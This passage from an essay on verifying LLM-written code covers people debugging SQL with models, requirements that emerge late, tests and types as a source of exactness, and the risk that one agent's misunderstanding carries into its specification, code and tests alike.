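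Some people also want to keep doing the thinking themselves. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan and Cao (2026) watched 16 people look for errors in queries. The participants trusted the model, but some withheld information from it so that it would act as a teaching assistant or a sounding board instead of solving the whole problem. They may have been guarding against what Margaret-Anne Storey calls "cognitive debt", the loss of understanding that developers suffer when agents write their code (cited in Willison, 2026).

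Intent also keeps changing during the work. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients had presumably forgotten to mention them earlier, but others may have found out what they wanted by seeing part of the software.

### Where the exactness went

One view of these developments is that conversation and tests now do what notation used to do. Take the request for the average of the positive numbers in the list 4, 0, −3, 8, 8, which had at least four readings. An agent can write the program, show the result of 6.67, and ask whether that is right. If the user agrees, the agent can save the example as a test:

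```
assert average([4, 0, -3, 8, 8]) == 20 / 3
```

This one line rules out counting zero as positive, ignoring repeated numbers, and using the median. The user can make all three decisions by recognizing the right answer, without reading the code.

The other view is that someone still has to be exact, but in writing the test instead of the code. The test is also written in formal language, and it doesn't specify what to do with a list that has no positive numbers, so someone has to add a second test for that case. A *type*, which states what kind of value a function can return, can help by allowing either a number or no result. A strict programming language will then reject any program that uses the average without handling the case where there is no result.

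Formal statements go further than tests because they can cover every possible input. For a program meant to sort lists, a computer can check a proof that the output is always in ascending order. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that condition, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The proof checker will catch any gap in the proof, but it can't detect that the statement omits something the user wanted.

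The second view describes more accurately where the guarantee comes from, but the first is right that users no longer have to write the notation themselves. The danger is that they will also stop checking it. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on agent-written tests. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into all three, and every test will still pass. Most participants who set or checked the conditions for accepting the work, or reviewed the tests, did not describe verification as a problem. This suggests that checking those conditions is a better use of a person's limited attention than checking every line of code, though it doesn't prove that these participants' software had fewer bugs.

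*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) proposes a way to involve people who can't read formal statements. Users first approve a plain-language description of what the program means, and software then verifies the code against it. The method still depends on users noticing when a description is wrong, which Virk and Liu's participants often failed to do.
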